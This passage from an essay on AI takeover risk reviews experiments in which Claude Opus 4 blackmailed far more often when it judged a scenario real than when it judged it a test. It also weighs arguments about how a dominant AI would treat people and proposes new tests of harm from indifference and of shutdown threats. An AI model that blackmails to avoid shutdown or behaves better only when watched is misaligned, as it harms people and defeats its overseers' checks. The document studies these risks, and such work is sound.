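All these models acted while humans could watch them, retrain them and switch them off. A dominant AI would face none of these constraints, which may change its behaviour a great deal. In one of its blackmail experiments, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to work out whether it was in a test before acting. The model blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it concluded that it was in a test. Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not match what it believes, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. As models get better at spotting tests, good results will be weaker evidence of how they would behave unobserved.

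The same gap offers some support to Christiano's suggestion that a victorious AI might treat people well in case its victory was a simulation, since Claude Opus 4 behaved much better when it thought somebody was checking. But an AI in that position would not feel secure, and if it became convinced its victory was real, it would lose this reason to treat people well.

The tests probably make models look worse than they are in one way, because Anthropic deliberately removed harmless ways to succeed. Anthropic says that current models generally prefer ethical methods when they have them, and a dominant AI would have plenty of harmless options. The fictional power grid is a reason not to rely on this too much, since the well-supplied agents there had the harmless option of waiting.

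The worst results may be role-play, since a model trained on many stories about murderous computers may be writing another one. Kutasov and colleagues' findings support that explanation for the older Claude models. But an AI with real power could still kill people if it slipped into the same malicious persona, and Levin raises this worry about a dominant AI.

Future systems may also differ from these in ways nobody can test yet. Several of the models in the simulations were already old when the results came out, and developers keep changing how they train new ones. Models tested on the same task behaved very differently from one another, so it is unwise to predict from any one of them what AI in general would do with power.

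### A better test

In each of these experiments, the harmful act is a deliberate way to get something, so none of them measures harm from indifference. To measure it, researchers could give an agent an ordinary job, such as managing a reservoir, where the easiest method slowly ruins the homes of people who have no influence over the agent. The instructions would not mention those people, but the agent could easily find out about them. The researchers would vary how much of its output the agent had to give up to protect the homes, from a tenth down to a millionth.

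Researchers could run every version with and without a threat of shutdown, and with scarce and abundant supplies, while keeping the harmful act the same. They would also need to check that an agent in the version without the threat understood that it was safe. If that agent still ruined the homes when protecting them took only a millionth of its output, fear and need could not explain the harm. The results would also show how much each model would give up for people, which Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about.

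Another experiment could test whether the effects of early threats last. Researchers could train some copies of a small model under constant threats of shutdown and others without any, then remove the threats and compare how the copies treat people over the following months of work. Both experiments would need hundreds of runs, hidden among real tasks so the agent has less reason to suspect a test. Researchers could also examine the model's internal activity for signs of suspicion rather than relying on what it writes.
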